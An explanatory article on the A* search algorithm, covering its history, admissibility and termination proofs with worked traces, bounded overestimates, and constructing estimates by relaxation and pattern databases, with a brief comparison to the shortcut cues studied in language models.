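# Heuristic Search, the A* Algorithm and the Heuristics of Language Models

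## Search problems, goal distances and two meanings of "heuristic"

A* (pronounced "A-star") is an algorithm that finds the lowest-cost path between two points in a network. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published it in 1968. Nilsson's history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) lists driving directions, computer games and sentence parsing among the algorithm's later uses. A* is a heuristic search method. It adds the cost of a path so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and works next on the path with the lowest total. The estimate is the "heuristic", a word that goes back to the Greek *heuriskein*, to find out.

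Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, also use the word "heuristic", but usually for a superficial cue that a model follows, such as a name that appears in both the question and one sentence of the text. The two meanings share an origin, so it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other without noticing.

### Problems as graphs

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with connections, called arcs, between some of them. Each arc has a cost and may run in only one direction. A search problem consists of a graph, a start node and one or more goal nodes. A solution is a path from the start to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its arcs.

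On a road map, each city is a node, each road is an arc, and the cost of an arc is the length of the road. The cost could also be the driving time or the toll, in which case a different route may be best.

In the eight-puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one square empty, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they reach a prescribed order. Each node is an arrangement of the whole board, and each slide is an arc of cost 1, so the lowest-cost path is the solution with the fewest moves. Doran and Michie (1966) report in *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program* that people new to the puzzle used roughly three times as many moves as they needed.

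Finding a proof is also a search problem. A node is the set of statements established so far, the start is the set of premises, and an arc is one application of a rule of inference, which adds a statement to the set. Suppose the premises are P, "if P then Q" and "if Q then R", and the theorem is R. One step adds Q, and a second adds R, which ends the search. Any set that contains R is a goal, so this problem has many goal nodes.

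Almost all of these graphs are too large to draw on paper or store in a computer. Half of all arrangements of the eight-puzzle are solvable, which leaves 181,440 nodes, few enough for brute force. P. D. A. Schofield wrote a program that worked outwards from the goal through all 20,160 solvable positions with the gap in the centre. Half the arrangements are also solvable in the fifteen-puzzle, the same game on a four-by-four board, but that leaves about 10.5 trillion nodes. A machine that handled a million of them per second would need four months to visit them all. The graph of proofs is infinite, because a rule that joins any two established statements with "and" always yields new statements, nearly all of them useless.

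A search program starts from a compact description of the graph and builds only the part it visits. The description has a start node, a test that recognises a goal, and a procedure that takes any node and lists its successors, the nodes one step away, with the cost of each step. Expanding a node means running that procedure on it to generate all its successors. The number of nodes expanded is the basic measure of search effort, which is separate from the quality of the path. Doran and Michie called a solution with a short path "elegant" and one that took little searching "economical".

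### The cost so far and the cost to come

A small map is enough to define the remaining quantities. The goal is 80 km due east of the start. Lakeside is on the straight line between them, 50 km from the start, but a lake blocks the way onward, and the road around it to the goal is 80 km long. Northfield is to the north-east, 55 km by road from both the start and the goal. Westend is 20 km west of the start, at the end of a dead-end road.

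| Town | g: road from the start (km) | h: straight line to the goal (km) | h*: shortest road to the goal (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 80 | 110 |
| Westend | 20 | 100 | 130 |
| Lakeside | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Northfield | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Goal | 110 | 0 | 0 |

For any node n, g(n) is the lowest cost of any path from the start to n that the search has found so far, so it can fall as the search goes on. For the goal, g is 130 km when the search has found only the road through Lakeside, and it drops to 110 km when the search finds the road through Northfield. The true lowest cost of getting from n to a goal is h*(n). The lowest cost of getting from the start to a goal is C*, which equals h* at the start and is 110 km here.

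A program doesn't have the h* column in advance. If it did, it wouldn't need to search, because a traveller could move from each town to the neighbour with the smallest sum of road length and h*. Instead, the program can use a heuristic function h(n), an estimate of h*(n) that it computes from the node itself. On a map, it can compute the straight-line distance from coordinates. This estimate can be far off. At Lakeside it is 30 km instead of 80 because it doesn't account for the lake. But no road is shorter than the straight line, so on this map h never overestimates h*.

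### Two searches that each use half the information

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra solved the shortest-path problem without any estimate. *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959) uses the fact that if a town R lies on the shortest route from P to Q, then the part of that route from P to R is the shortest way to R. The algorithm can therefore build shortest routes in order of increasing length. It keeps one group of nodes whose shortest distance it has settled and a second group, usually called the open list, that it has reached but not yet settled. At each step it settles the open node with the smallest g, then checks whether the arcs leading out of that node reach any node for the first time or by a shorter path than before.

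On the small map, the search settles the start, then Westend at 20 km, Lakeside at 50, Northfield at 55 and the goal at 110. If no arc has a negative length, the route it finds is certain to be the shortest, because it would already have found any shorter one. However, the search spreads in all directions alike. It visits Westend first, though Westend lies in the wrong direction, and on a real map it would settle every town nearer to the start than the goal is.

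The Graph Traverser, the program that Doran and Michie wrote at the University of Edinburgh, scored each node only by its estimated distance from the goal, ignoring the distance already travelled. It always expanded the node with the lowest score, wherever it was in the graph. On the small map, such a search expands the start, goes to Lakeside because 30 is the smallest estimate, finds the goal from there and stops. It expands two nodes where Dijkstra's algorithm expanded four, but its 130 km route is 20 km longer than necessary. Doran and Michie openly accepted longer routes because they wanted to search as little as possible and were content with any path.

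Their estimates did not have to be distances. For the eight-puzzle, one score combined how far each tile was from its home square with a penalty for tiles that were not followed by their proper neighbour around the edge of the board. This score is not a number of moves, but the Graph Traverser used it only to rank nodes, so its usefulness depended on its rank correlation with the true distance. A function with a correlation of one was, in their terms, infallible. One with zero correlation was useless, and one with a negative correlation was worse than useless because it steered the search away from the goal.

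### Shakey and the sum

The two halves came together in Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey moved among large blocks in a set of rooms and had to plan a route around them before setting off. According to Nilsson, the program represented this problem as a graph by placing "way points" near the corners of the obstacles and connecting any two that had a clear straight line between them.

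Search methods guaranteed to find the shortest route already existed, but the group wanted one that would stay efficient on much larger problems. Nilsson knew of Doran and Michie's program and proposed scoring each way point by its "airline distance" to the goal, ignoring obstacles. Raphael, who was directing the work on Shakey, observed that a better score would be the distance travelled so far (g) plus Nilsson's estimate (h). Hart recalled sitting at home staring at the wall for more than an hour before he concluded that the search would always find a shortest path with any estimate that never exceeded the actual remaining distance. The three then worked out the proofs. They named the method A*, where "A" stands for "algorithm" and the star marks the property of finding shortest paths.

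On the small map the sums are 80 for Lakeside, 105 for Northfield and 120 for Westend. The search still tries Lakeside first, but the road around the lake brings that route to 130 km, so it tries Northfield next and finds the 110 km route before it gets to Westend. According to Nilsson, the estimate pulls the search towards the goal, and the distance already covered keeps it from following a promising but futile path forever. A good ranking was enough for the Graph Traverser, but h must now be in the same units as the costs to which the algorithm adds it.

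The leading journals of the day rejected the A* paper. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Hart guesses that editors saw the theorems and sent the manuscript to mathematicians. The proofs covered only finite graphs, and Hart, Nilsson and Raphael thought a mathematician would see no difference between a graph with ten nodes and one with ten trillion. The difference matters greatly to anyone who has to run the search, and the fifteen-puzzle has about ten trillion reachable positions.

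### The heuristics of psychology

The word "heuristic" already had a long history outside computing when A* appeared. *Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) divides that history into two traditions. In mathematics, operations research and artificial intelligence, a heuristic mainly prescribes a procedure for finding a reasonable solution when an exhaustive one is infeasible. In 1945, for example, the mathematician George Pólya advised finding an analogous problem, or breaking the problem into parts and recombining them. In psychology and biology, a heuristic mainly describes how people and other animals make decisions.

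Herbert Simon worked on both kinds of heuristic. With Allen Newell he built the General Problem Solver, a program that looked for the most important difference between its current state and the goal and tried to reduce it. He also studied how people decide with limited information and ability to calculate, which he called bounded rationality. One of his proposals was satisficing, in which a person sets a minimum standard and takes the first option that meets it instead of comparing all the options.

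The most widely known sense of "heuristic" today comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* described three heuristics that people use to estimate probabilities and quantities. Each replaces a hard question with an easier one. With representativeness, people judge whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class. With availability, they judge how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind, so a person who has just read about a plane crash may overrate the danger of flying. With anchoring, they start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it. Tversky and Kahneman considered these methods economical and usually effective, but prone to systematic and predictable errors. Later work focused on the errors, and "heuristic" came to suggest a fallible mental shortcut.

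Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues disputed that reading from the 1990s on. They argued that a heuristic's success depends on how well it fits the environment in which people use it. Hertwig and Pachur support this with a comparison across 19 sets of real-world data, in which each method had to infer, for example, which of two cities had the higher rate of homelessness. One simple rule, take-the-best, checks one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first cue that separates the two cities. When the methods could learn from only three to ten examples, take-the-best was more accurate than linear regression and another standard statistical method, both of which use every cue, presumably because so few examples do not allow reliable weights. This is good evidence that ignoring information does not always reduce accuracy. However, the result concerns averages over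 many questions and does not guarantee any single answer, whereas Hart's condition covers every problem that satisfies it.

### Shortcuts in language models

Researchers have carried the psychological sense of "heuristic" over to language models, mostly in its unflattering version. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, it predicts a word or a fragment of a word, adds this to the text and predicts again. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

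In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) studied such chains with small arithmetic stories. In one, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The task is to find how many Judy has. The shortest solution takes three steps, finding that Peggy has 5, Walter 7 and Judy 9. Aoki and colleagues represent the task as a graph whose nodes are the sets of facts stated so far, and count the steps remaining from each node to the answer. With a cost of 1 per step, that count is h*. Working out how many apples Judy's mother has is a valid step in this graph, but it does not reduce the number of steps remaining.

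However, the sentence about Judy's mother and the question both contain the name "Judy". A model that picks the sentence for that reason is following a shortcut, relying on a surface cue instead of working out what the problem needs. Aoki and colleagues call such cues heuristics. Besides shared names, they look at a sentence's position at the beginning of the text and the presence of a word such as "not", which models may tend to avoid. They note that the heuristic in A* is a narrower concept, tied to the distance to the goal.

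Both kinds of heuristic influence the next step through a graph, and both take much less computation than working out the true distance. Hart's condition lets A* use a crude estimate safely. The straight-line estimate past Lakeside was wrong by 50 km, but the algorithm still found the shortest route, with one unnecessary expansion. Does any similar condition make a language model's shortcuts safe?

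## Running A* and checking that its answer is the cheapest

To find a counterpart of Hart's condition for language models, we need to know what the condition does in A*. It works together with a stopping rule and a few requirements on the graph. If any of these fails, A* can return the wrong path or run forever. A four-node graph is enough to show most of this by hand.

### The procedure

For every node it generates, A* records g and a pointer to the previous node on the cheapest path found so far. A node is open while it awaits expansion and closed once A* has expanded it. The order of work depends on the score

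f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

which estimates the cost of the cheapest complete path through n. The steps below are close to those that Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A**, set out for a wider family of searches.

1. Put the start on the open list with g = 0.
2. If the open list is empty, stop and report that no path exists.
3. Take the node with the smallest f off the open list. If several nodes tie, prefer a goal, and otherwise take any of them.
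4. If that node is a goal, stop. Its g is the cost of the answer, and the pointers lead back along the path to the start.
5. Otherwise, mark the node closed and expand it. For each successor, add the cost of the arc to the node's g. If the successor is new, record this sum as its g, set its pointer and put it on the open list. If the successor already has a g and the new sum is lower, replace the g and the pointer, and if the successor was closed, put it back on the open list. Ignore any sum that is not an improvement.
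6. Return to step 2.

Reopening means putting a closed node back on the open list. If h is 0 at every node, then f equals g and A* is Dijkstra's algorithm.

### A trace on four nodes

The example graph has a start S, a goal G and two nodes between them, A and C. Its arcs are S→A at cost 1, S→C at cost 3, A→C at cost 1 and C→G at cost 4. The only two paths to the goal are S-A-C-G, which costs 6, and S-C-G, which costs 7, so C* is 6.

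| Node | h (estimate) | h* (true remaining cost) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 6 |
| A | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 0 |

A* runs through this graph in four selections.

| Node selected | Result | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S, f = 5 | A gets g = 1 and f = 5; C gets g = 3 and f = 6 | A (5), C (6) |
| A, f = 5 | C's g drops from 3 to 2 and its f from 6 to 5; its pointer moves from S to A | C (5) |
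| C, f = 5 | G gets g = 6 and f = 6 | G (6) |
| G, f = 6 | G is a goal, so the search stops | empty |

The pointers run from G to C to A to S, so the answer is S-A-C-G at cost 6. A* first reached C by the direct arc from S, then found a lower-cost path to C when it expanded A.

In this run C was still open when A* found the cheaper path, so there was nothing to reopen. If the estimates are instead 5 at A and 2 at C, neither of which is above h*, then C has f = 5 and A has f = 6. A* therefore expands C first, with g = 3, and puts G on the open list at 7. Then it expands A, finds a path to C that costs 2, and reopens C. The second expansion of C lowers G to 6, and A* returns the same path after four expansions instead of three. Reopening never happens if the estimate is consistent, meaning that no step lowers it by more than the step's cost.

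### Why a dearer path cannot come first

An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, meaning that h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every node. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved in 1968 that A* with an admissible estimate returns a cheapest path whenever a path to a goal exists and the graph meets some mild conditions. The proof follows one cheapest path, which isn't given to A*, and shows that until the search ends, some node on that path is always waiting to be expanded. Let g*(n) be the true lowest cost of getting from the start to n.

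**Some open node on the cheapest path has an exact g.** At first this node is the start, with g = 0. Once the start is closed, let p be the last closed node on the path whose g is exact. Such a node exists because the start always qualifies. The search ends when A* selects a goal, so p is not the goal and the path has a next node, q. When A* expanded p, it compared q's g with g*(p) plus the cost of the arc from p to q, and kept the lower value. That sum is g*(q), because part of a cheapest path is itself a cheapest path, as Dijkstra had noted. No path to q costs less than g*(q), so g(q) is exact. This means q is open, because p is the last closed node on the path with an exact g.

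This step relies on A* reopening a closed node whenever its g falls. Any node that is still closed therefore had its current g when A* last expanded it. Without reopening, A* might have computed q's cost from an outdated, higher g at p.

**The f of that node is at most C\*.** Its f is g\*(q) + h(q). Because h is admissible, f is at most g\*(q) + h\*(q), which is C\*, the cost of the cheapest path.

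**A\* therefore cannot select a goal reached by a path that costs more than C\*.** At a goal, h is 0, so f is the cost of the path found. If that cost is above C\*, q has a smaller f, so A\* selects q or some other node before the goal. This holds throughout the search, so when A\* does select a goal, the path found costs C\*.

**The search eventually ends.** Every node A* selects has f ≤ C*, so if h is never negative, it also has g ≤ C*. If every arc costs at least some fixed amount δ > 0, a path that costs C* or less has at most C*/δ arcs. In the example δ is 1, so no such path has more than six arcs. If each node also has finitely many successors, there are finitely many such paths. A* uses a new path to a node only if it is strictly cheaper than the last one, so it never uses the same path twice and must eventually run out of paths.

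The trace illustrates this argument. After the first expansion, A and C are both open and on the cheapest path, but only A has an exact g, and its f is 5. After the second, C is open with an exact g, and its f is also 5. After the third, G is open with an exact g, and its f is 6. None of these f values is above C*. Newer results use the same step. For example, *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A** (2025) bounds the expected extra cost when the estimate is inconsistent, and the proof relies on g being exact at a node on a cheapest path if A* may reopen nodes.

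*LeanPlan* (2026), a planning system, contains an A* search written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks proofs. It includes a proof that any plan the search returns leads from the initial state to a goal. A second proof shows that, when every step costs 1, the search finishes if its step allowance is greater than N(N+1)+1, where N is the number of well-formed states. If N is 181,440, the number of solvable positions in the eight-puzzle, this bound is about 33 billion steps. The bound is very loose, so it gives little indication of how long a typical run takes.

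### Stopping when a goal first appears

Step 4 of the procedure tests whether a node is a goal when A* selects it. Testing earlier, when A* generates the node, can return a path that isn't the cheapest. If the example also had an arc S→G of cost 8, expanding S would immediately generate G with g = 8. A search that stopped there would return a path of cost 8, although one of cost 6 exists.

A* with the proper rule puts G on the open list at 8 and continues, because A is on the list at 5 and C at 6. It expands A, then C, which lowers G's g to 6, and only then selects G. A search that stops as soon as it generates G would return the path of cost 8 even if h equalled h* at every node, because the first expansion would still generate G at that cost. The error has no upper limit, since the arc from the start node to G could cost 800 instead of 8.

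Stopping when the goal is first generated would also give the wrong answer on the map with Lakeside and Northfield, because A* generates the goal from Lakeside at 130 km before it finds the 110 km route. When A* selects the goal at 110 km, Westend is still open with f = 120. The estimate never exceeds the true distance, so no route through Westend can be shorter than 120 km, and A* can leave it unexplored.

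### Requirements on the graph and the estimate

A* cannot run forever on the four-node graph, but it can on infinite graphs. *Formal Properties of A\**, a set of lecture slides by Stein, Lettmann and Hagen, illustrates how this happens.

On an infinite graph, A* can fail if arc costs shrink towards zero. Suppose an endless path leaves the start with arcs of cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a separate arc of cost 1 leads straight to a goal. If h is 0 everywhere, the nodes on the endless path have f = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, always below 1, so A* keeps following that path and never selects the goal. With shrinking costs there may not even be a cheapest path, because for every path to a goal there may be a cheaper one. Requiring every arc to cost at least δ > 0 rules out both problems. Stein and colleagues remark that it is enough for a path's cost to exceed any given limit once the path is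 long enough. On a finite graph, arcs of cost 0 do no harm, and A* still terminates.

Negative arc costs can leave even a finite graph with no cheapest path, because if the arcs around a loop add up to less than zero, each lap lowers the path's cost.

Each node must also have finitely many successors, since A* cannot otherwise finish expanding it. This constraint matters in the search for proofs, because ordinary logic allows the step from P to "P or X" for any statement X. A program that lists every application of that rule would never finish expanding its first node.

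The estimate h must not be negative, which is easy to overlook because h ≤ h* only limits it from above. Suppose S also leads to an endless path whose arcs each cost 1, and h is −1, −2, −3 and so on along it. The path never reaches a goal, so h* is infinite there and h doesn't exceed it. But g rises by as much as h falls, so f stays at 0 and A* never returns to A. Together, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ h* also force h to be 0 at every goal, which the proof needs for f to equal the cost of a finished path.

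The proof also assumes that h gives the same value each time A* evaluates the same node. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the classic results do not apply directly to estimates that change as the search learns more, and works out conditions under which such searches still return cheapest paths. The example graph shows what can go wrong. Suppose h(C) is 1 when A* first generates C and 3 later on, both below the true 4. C starts with g = 3 and f = 4, so A* expands it first and puts G on the open list at 7. Then A* expands A and finds a cheaper path to C, with g = 2 and f = 2 + 3 = 5.

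The procedure as Dechter and Pearl wrote it compares the new f with the old one. Since 5 is higher than 4, it discards the cheaper path and returns S-C-G at cost 7. Comparing g, as in step 5 above, avoids the error because 2 is lower than 3. The two comparisons always agree if h is fixed but can disagree if it varies, so Farreny (1999), in *Completeness and Admissibility for General Heuristic Search Algorithms*, treats the two update rules as separate types of algorithm. He proves that the version that compares g still finds a path when h varies between 0 and h*.

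If the graph has no path to a goal, none of these conditions guarantees that A* will stop. On a finite graph, it stops once it has expanded every node it can reach, which for an unsolvable arrangement of the fifteen-puzzle means about 10.5 trillion positions. On an infinite graph, it may never stop.

### When the estimate is too high

If h(A) in the original four-node graph is raised from 4 to 7 and nothing else changes, the estimate is 2 too high, because the true remaining cost at A is 5. Expanding S now gives A an f of 8 and C an f of 6. A* expands C and generates G with g = 7 and f = 7. Since 7 is less than 8, it selects G and returns S-C-G at cost 7. It never expands A, so it never finds the lower-cost path to C through A.

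The second step of the proof fails. A is still an open node on the cheapest path, and its g is still exact, but its f is 8 instead of at most 6. The search still ends with a path to the goal. According to Dechter and Pearl, A* terminates with any nonnegative estimate if a path to a goal exists, so an overestimate can make A* return a path that isn't the cheapest, but it can't stop A* from finding a path.

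The loss has a limit. Suppose that h is never more than e above the truth, so that h(n) ≤ h*(n) + e at every node. Then the path that A* returns costs at most C* + e. Stein and Lettmann, in *Relaxed Models*, credit the result to work by Harris in 1974. The proof needs only a small change to the one above:

1. As before, some open node q on a cheapest path has an exact g. This step never used h.
2. The f of q is g*(q) + h(q), which is at most g*(q) + h*(q) + e, or C* + e.
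3. When A* selects a goal, the goal's f is no larger than q's, so it is at most C* + e. The cost of the path is no larger than the goal's f, because h is not negative.

In the example, e is 2 and C* is 6, so the bound is 8, and A* returned a path within it, of cost 7. The returned path's cost can also equal the bound. If S→C cost 4 instead of 3, the path S-C-G would cost 8. A* would expand S and then C, leaving A and G open with f = 8. The tie-breaking rule selects the goal, so A* would return the path of cost 8, which is C* + e. If S→C cost 5, G would have f = 9, so A* would expand A before selecting G and would return the cheapest path.

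An additive limit differs from the limit for weighted A*, which multiplies an admissible estimate by a constant and can return a path whose cost exceeds C* by a proportion of C*. The additive limit also depends on the worst overestimate, not the average. If h is accurate at a million nodes but 50 too high at one node on the cheapest path, A* can return a path that costs up to 50 more than C*. Overestimates elsewhere cannot raise the limit, because the proof uses h only along a single cheapest path. But if h also overestimates on the cheapest path, overestimates elsewhere can make A* miss the second-best path too and return a more expensive one within the limit.

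Dechter and Pearl proved a sharper bound that applies to any estimate, however wrong. For each path to a goal, take the highest f along it, and let M be the lowest of these maxima. The path that A* returns costs at most M. With h(A) = 7, the values along S-A-C-G are 5, 8, 5 and 6, so the maximum is 8. Those along S-C-G are 5, 6 and 7, so the maximum is 7. M is therefore 7, which is the cost of the path that A* returned. The additive bound follows from this one, since no f along a cheapest path exceeds C* + e. M is mainly useful for analysis, because computing it requires knowing the paths that the search is supposed to find.

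The number e is just as hard to know in advance, since it compares the estimate with h*. Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues avoid this problem in *Alternative Forms of Bounded Suboptimal Search* (2012) by using two estimates, one admissible and one that may be too high. The search uses the second estimate at each node, but caps it at the first plus a chosen allowance γ. The capped value is at most h* + γ, so the answer costs at most C* + γ no matter how bad the second estimate is.

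In the example, the admissible estimate at A is 4 and the untrusted one is 7. With γ = 1, the cap lowers the 7 to 5, so A ties with C at f = 6. A* finds the path of cost 6 whichever of the two it expands first, although the guarantee would have allowed a path of cost 7. The method still needs an admissible estimate to set the cap.

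## Building an estimate that never overshoots

A*'s guarantee of finding a least-cost path depends on h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every node. Nobody can check this node by node, because there are too many nodes and h* is unknown. Yet people are easily convinced that the tiles of a sliding puzzle cannot reach their goal positions in fewer moves than the sum of their distances from those positions. In *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, Pearl (1983) proposed that this confidence comes from imagining a puzzle with fewer restrictions, solving it exactly, and using the cost of that solution as the estimate.

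### Dropping a rule

A relaxed problem is the original problem with one or more of its rules removed. The straight-line distance is the exact length of the shortest route in a relaxed problem where the traveller may leave the road. From Lakeside, that route crosses the lake and reaches the goal in 30 km, while the drive around the lake is 80 km.

The relaxed cost cannot exceed the true one, for the following reasons:

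1. Removing a restriction never takes a move away. Every path from n to a goal in the original problem is still available in the relaxed problem, at the same cost.
2. One of these paths is the cheapest original path, which costs h*(n).
3. The cheapest relaxed path costs no more than any other relaxed path, so it costs at most h*(n).

If h(n) is the cost of the cheapest relaxed path from n, then h is admissible at every node. Adding a restriction, by contrast, can remove the cheapest path and push the estimate above the true cost. Relaxed costs also pass a local test, explained in the next section, that proves admissibility.

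In the sliding-tile puzzle, a tile may move from one square to another if the two squares are adjacent and the second is empty. Pearl derives the two standard estimates by deleting these conditions.

If we delete both conditions, a tile can jump to any square in one move, even onto another tile. Each misplaced tile then needs exactly one move, so the relaxed cost is the number of misplaced tiles. If we delete only the condition that the second square is empty, a tile can move to any neighbouring square, occupied or not. Each tile then takes a shortest route to its goal square regardless of the others, so the relaxed cost is the sum of the tiles' horizontal and vertical distances from their goal squares, known as the Manhattan distance.

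Russell and Norvig compute both estimates for the following position in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence A Modern Approach*.

| Row | Start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 7, 2, 4 | gap, 1, 2 |
| Middle | 5, gap, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Bottom | 8, 3, 1 | 6, 7, 8 |

All eight tiles are out of place, so the misplaced-tiles estimate is 8. The Manhattan distance is 18:

| Tile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
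|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows to cross | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Columns to cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Distance | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The shortest solution takes 26 moves, so both estimates are low, as they should be. Neither counts the gap, because that could make an estimate too high. One move from the goal, a tile and the gap are both out of place, so counting the gap would give an estimate of 2.

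A third relaxation keeps the condition that the second square is empty but deletes adjacency, so any tile can jump into the gap. In the example position, tiles 4, 2, 1, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 7 can jump home in that order, so the relaxed problem takes 8 moves, the same as the number of misplaced tiles. The estimate is higher than that number only when the gap reaches its own home square while some tiles are still out of place, because one of them must then move into the gap just to free a square. According to Pearl, this estimate first appeared in 1979, eleven years after A*, although it comes from the same list of conditions as the other two.

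The method also works outside puzzles. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest tour. The unfinished part of a tour links all the remaining cities without branching. If we allow branches, a program can find the shortest way to link the cities in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of cities. Every unbranched route is also a way of linking the cities, so this estimate is never longer than the shortest unbranched route.

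A program can delete conditions by itself if the rules of the problem are written in a formal language. Russell and Norvig describe ABSOLVER, a 1993 program by Armand Prieditis that did this and found a better estimate for the eight-puzzle than any known before.

### Why h = 0 is safe and useless

The most extreme relaxation lets the searcher go from any node to the goal at zero cost, so h = 0 is admissible on every graph without negative costs. This heuristic gives no guidance, and A* with h = 0 is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm. Admissibility only prevents an estimate from being too high, so an estimate can be admissible without containing any information about the problem.

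How much an estimate helps depends on how close it comes to h* from below. A* cannot select a goal while any open node has f below C*, so it must expand every node it reaches for which

h(n) < C* − g(n).

In the example position, C* is 26. When A* reaches a position 12 moves from the start, it must expand that position if h is below 14 and never expands it if h is above 14. With h = 0, it must expand every such position. One admissible estimate dominates another if it is at least as high at every node and higher at some. Manhattan distance dominates the number of misplaced tiles, because every misplaced tile is at least one square from home.

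Russell and Norvig measured the difference on 1,200 random eight-puzzles, 100 for each even solution length from 2 to 24. They counted the nodes, or successors, that each search generated. For solutions of 12 moves, A* generated an average of 227 nodes with misplaced tiles and 73 with Manhattan distance. For 24 moves, the averages were 39,135 and 1,641, so the advantage of Manhattan distance grew from a factor of 3 to a factor of 24. A search without any estimate generated 3.6 million nodes at 12 moves, about twenty times the number of positions in the puzzle, because it keeps no record of the positions it has visited and generates the same ones repeatedly.

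*Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search* (Holte, 2010) uses a small graph to show that a dominant heuristic does not always reduce the work A* does. The cheapest path runs from the start through A and B to the goal and costs 4. With low estimates, A and B have f = 3, so A* expands them early, puts the goal on the open list at f = 4 and stops after four expansions. If we raise the estimates at A and B to their true values, both nodes have f = 4. The graph has many other nodes with f = 4, and A* cannot tell A and B apart from them, so it may expand many of them before it reaches the goal. Low estimates are therefore useful on the cheapest path itself. This exception involves only nodes whose f equals C*, but there can be many of these in puzzles where every move costs 1.

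### The relaxed problem must be easy

A program computes h at every node it generates, so a relaxed problem is useful only if it is quick to solve. Misplaced tiles and Manhattan distance are quick to compute because their relaxed puzzles break up into eight separate problems, one for each tile. Removing a rule does not always split a puzzle this way. Pearl gives the example of an eight-puzzle in which tiles may also jump over each other along the main diagonals. Solutions may be shorter, but each position has more successors, and nobody can tell in advance whether the new puzzle is easier to search.

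A program can solve the relaxed problem with another A* search, but Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992) proved in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates for the A* Algorithm* that this doesn't reduce the total amount of searching. Let h₂ be a crude estimate that takes no searching, and let h₁ be the exact cost of a relaxed problem, which the program finds by running A* on that problem with h₂ as its guide. The main search could use h₁, or use h₂ directly and skip the extra searches.

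Suppose that the direct search must expand a node n, so g(n) + h₂(n) < C*. Suppose also that the search with h₁ avoids n because it stops at an earlier node p on the way there, where g(p) + h₁(p) ≥ C*. To find h₁(p), the program had to search the relaxed problem from p. The cost from p to n is no higher in the relaxed problem than in the original, so that cost plus h₂(n) is less than C* − g(p), and therefore less than h₁(p). Since h₁(p) is the cost of the relaxed solution, and A* must expand every node it reaches with an f below the solution cost, the extra search expanded n. Apart from nodes that tie with the solution cost, every node that the better estimate saves in the main search is therefore expanded in one of the extra searches.

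If h₂ is 0, the theorem reduces to Valtorta's 1984 result that an estimate computed by blind search never beats Dijkstra's algorithm. The theorem assumes that the program searches the relaxed problem node by node, so it does not apply when the program breaks that problem into independent parts.

### Taking the maximum or the sum

Designers often have several admissible estimates, none of which dominates the others. They can safely take the highest value at each node, because if every estimate is at most h*(n), so is the largest. The maximum dominates each estimate it combines, and the only drawback is the time needed to compute them all.

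Adding estimates is riskier. In the example position, misplaced tiles and Manhattan distance add up to 8 + 18 = 26, which happens to equal the true cost. But one move from the goal, both estimates are 1, and their sum of 2 is too high because it counts the same move twice.

Adding estimates is safe when no move counts toward more than one of them. *Disjoint pattern database heuristics* (Korf and Felner, 2002) states the condition for puzzles with several subgoals. We must be able to divide the subgoals into groups so that each move affects only one group. Manhattan distance meets this condition because each slide moves one tile by one square, so we can add the eight tiles' distances.

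One twist of a Rubik's Cube moves four corner pieces and four edge pieces, and can bring all eight closer to home at once. The sum of the pieces' distances from home is therefore not admissible. Dividing the sum by eight makes it admissible but gives a very low estimate.

### Pattern databases

Manhattan distance is too low because it ignores that tiles block each other. The linear-conflict estimate accounts for one simple kind of blocking. If two tiles are both in their home row or column but in the wrong order, one must move out to let the other pass and then come back, which adds two moves to the Manhattan distance. The example position has no such conflicts, so the estimate stays at 18.

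A pattern database accounts for blocking among whole groups of tiles. For the eight-puzzle, a designer might choose tiles 1 to 4 and treat the other four as identical. A position in this simplified puzzle depends only on where tiles 1 to 4 and the gap are, which gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 combinations instead of 181,440 positions. A program searches backwards once from the goal and stores the number of moves to each combination. During the real search, it looks up the current position's combination and uses the stored number as h.

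The stored number is admissible because any solution of the full puzzle also puts tiles 1 to 4 in their goal positions. Holte (2014) generalizes this argument. If we map every node of a graph to a node of another graph without making any distance longer, then distances to the goal in the second graph are admissible estimates for the first. Such a map can merge many nodes into one, which makes the second graph small enough to search completely. The program searches this graph only once for each goal and reuses the table for every puzzle with that goal, so building the table can add negligible time per puzzle.

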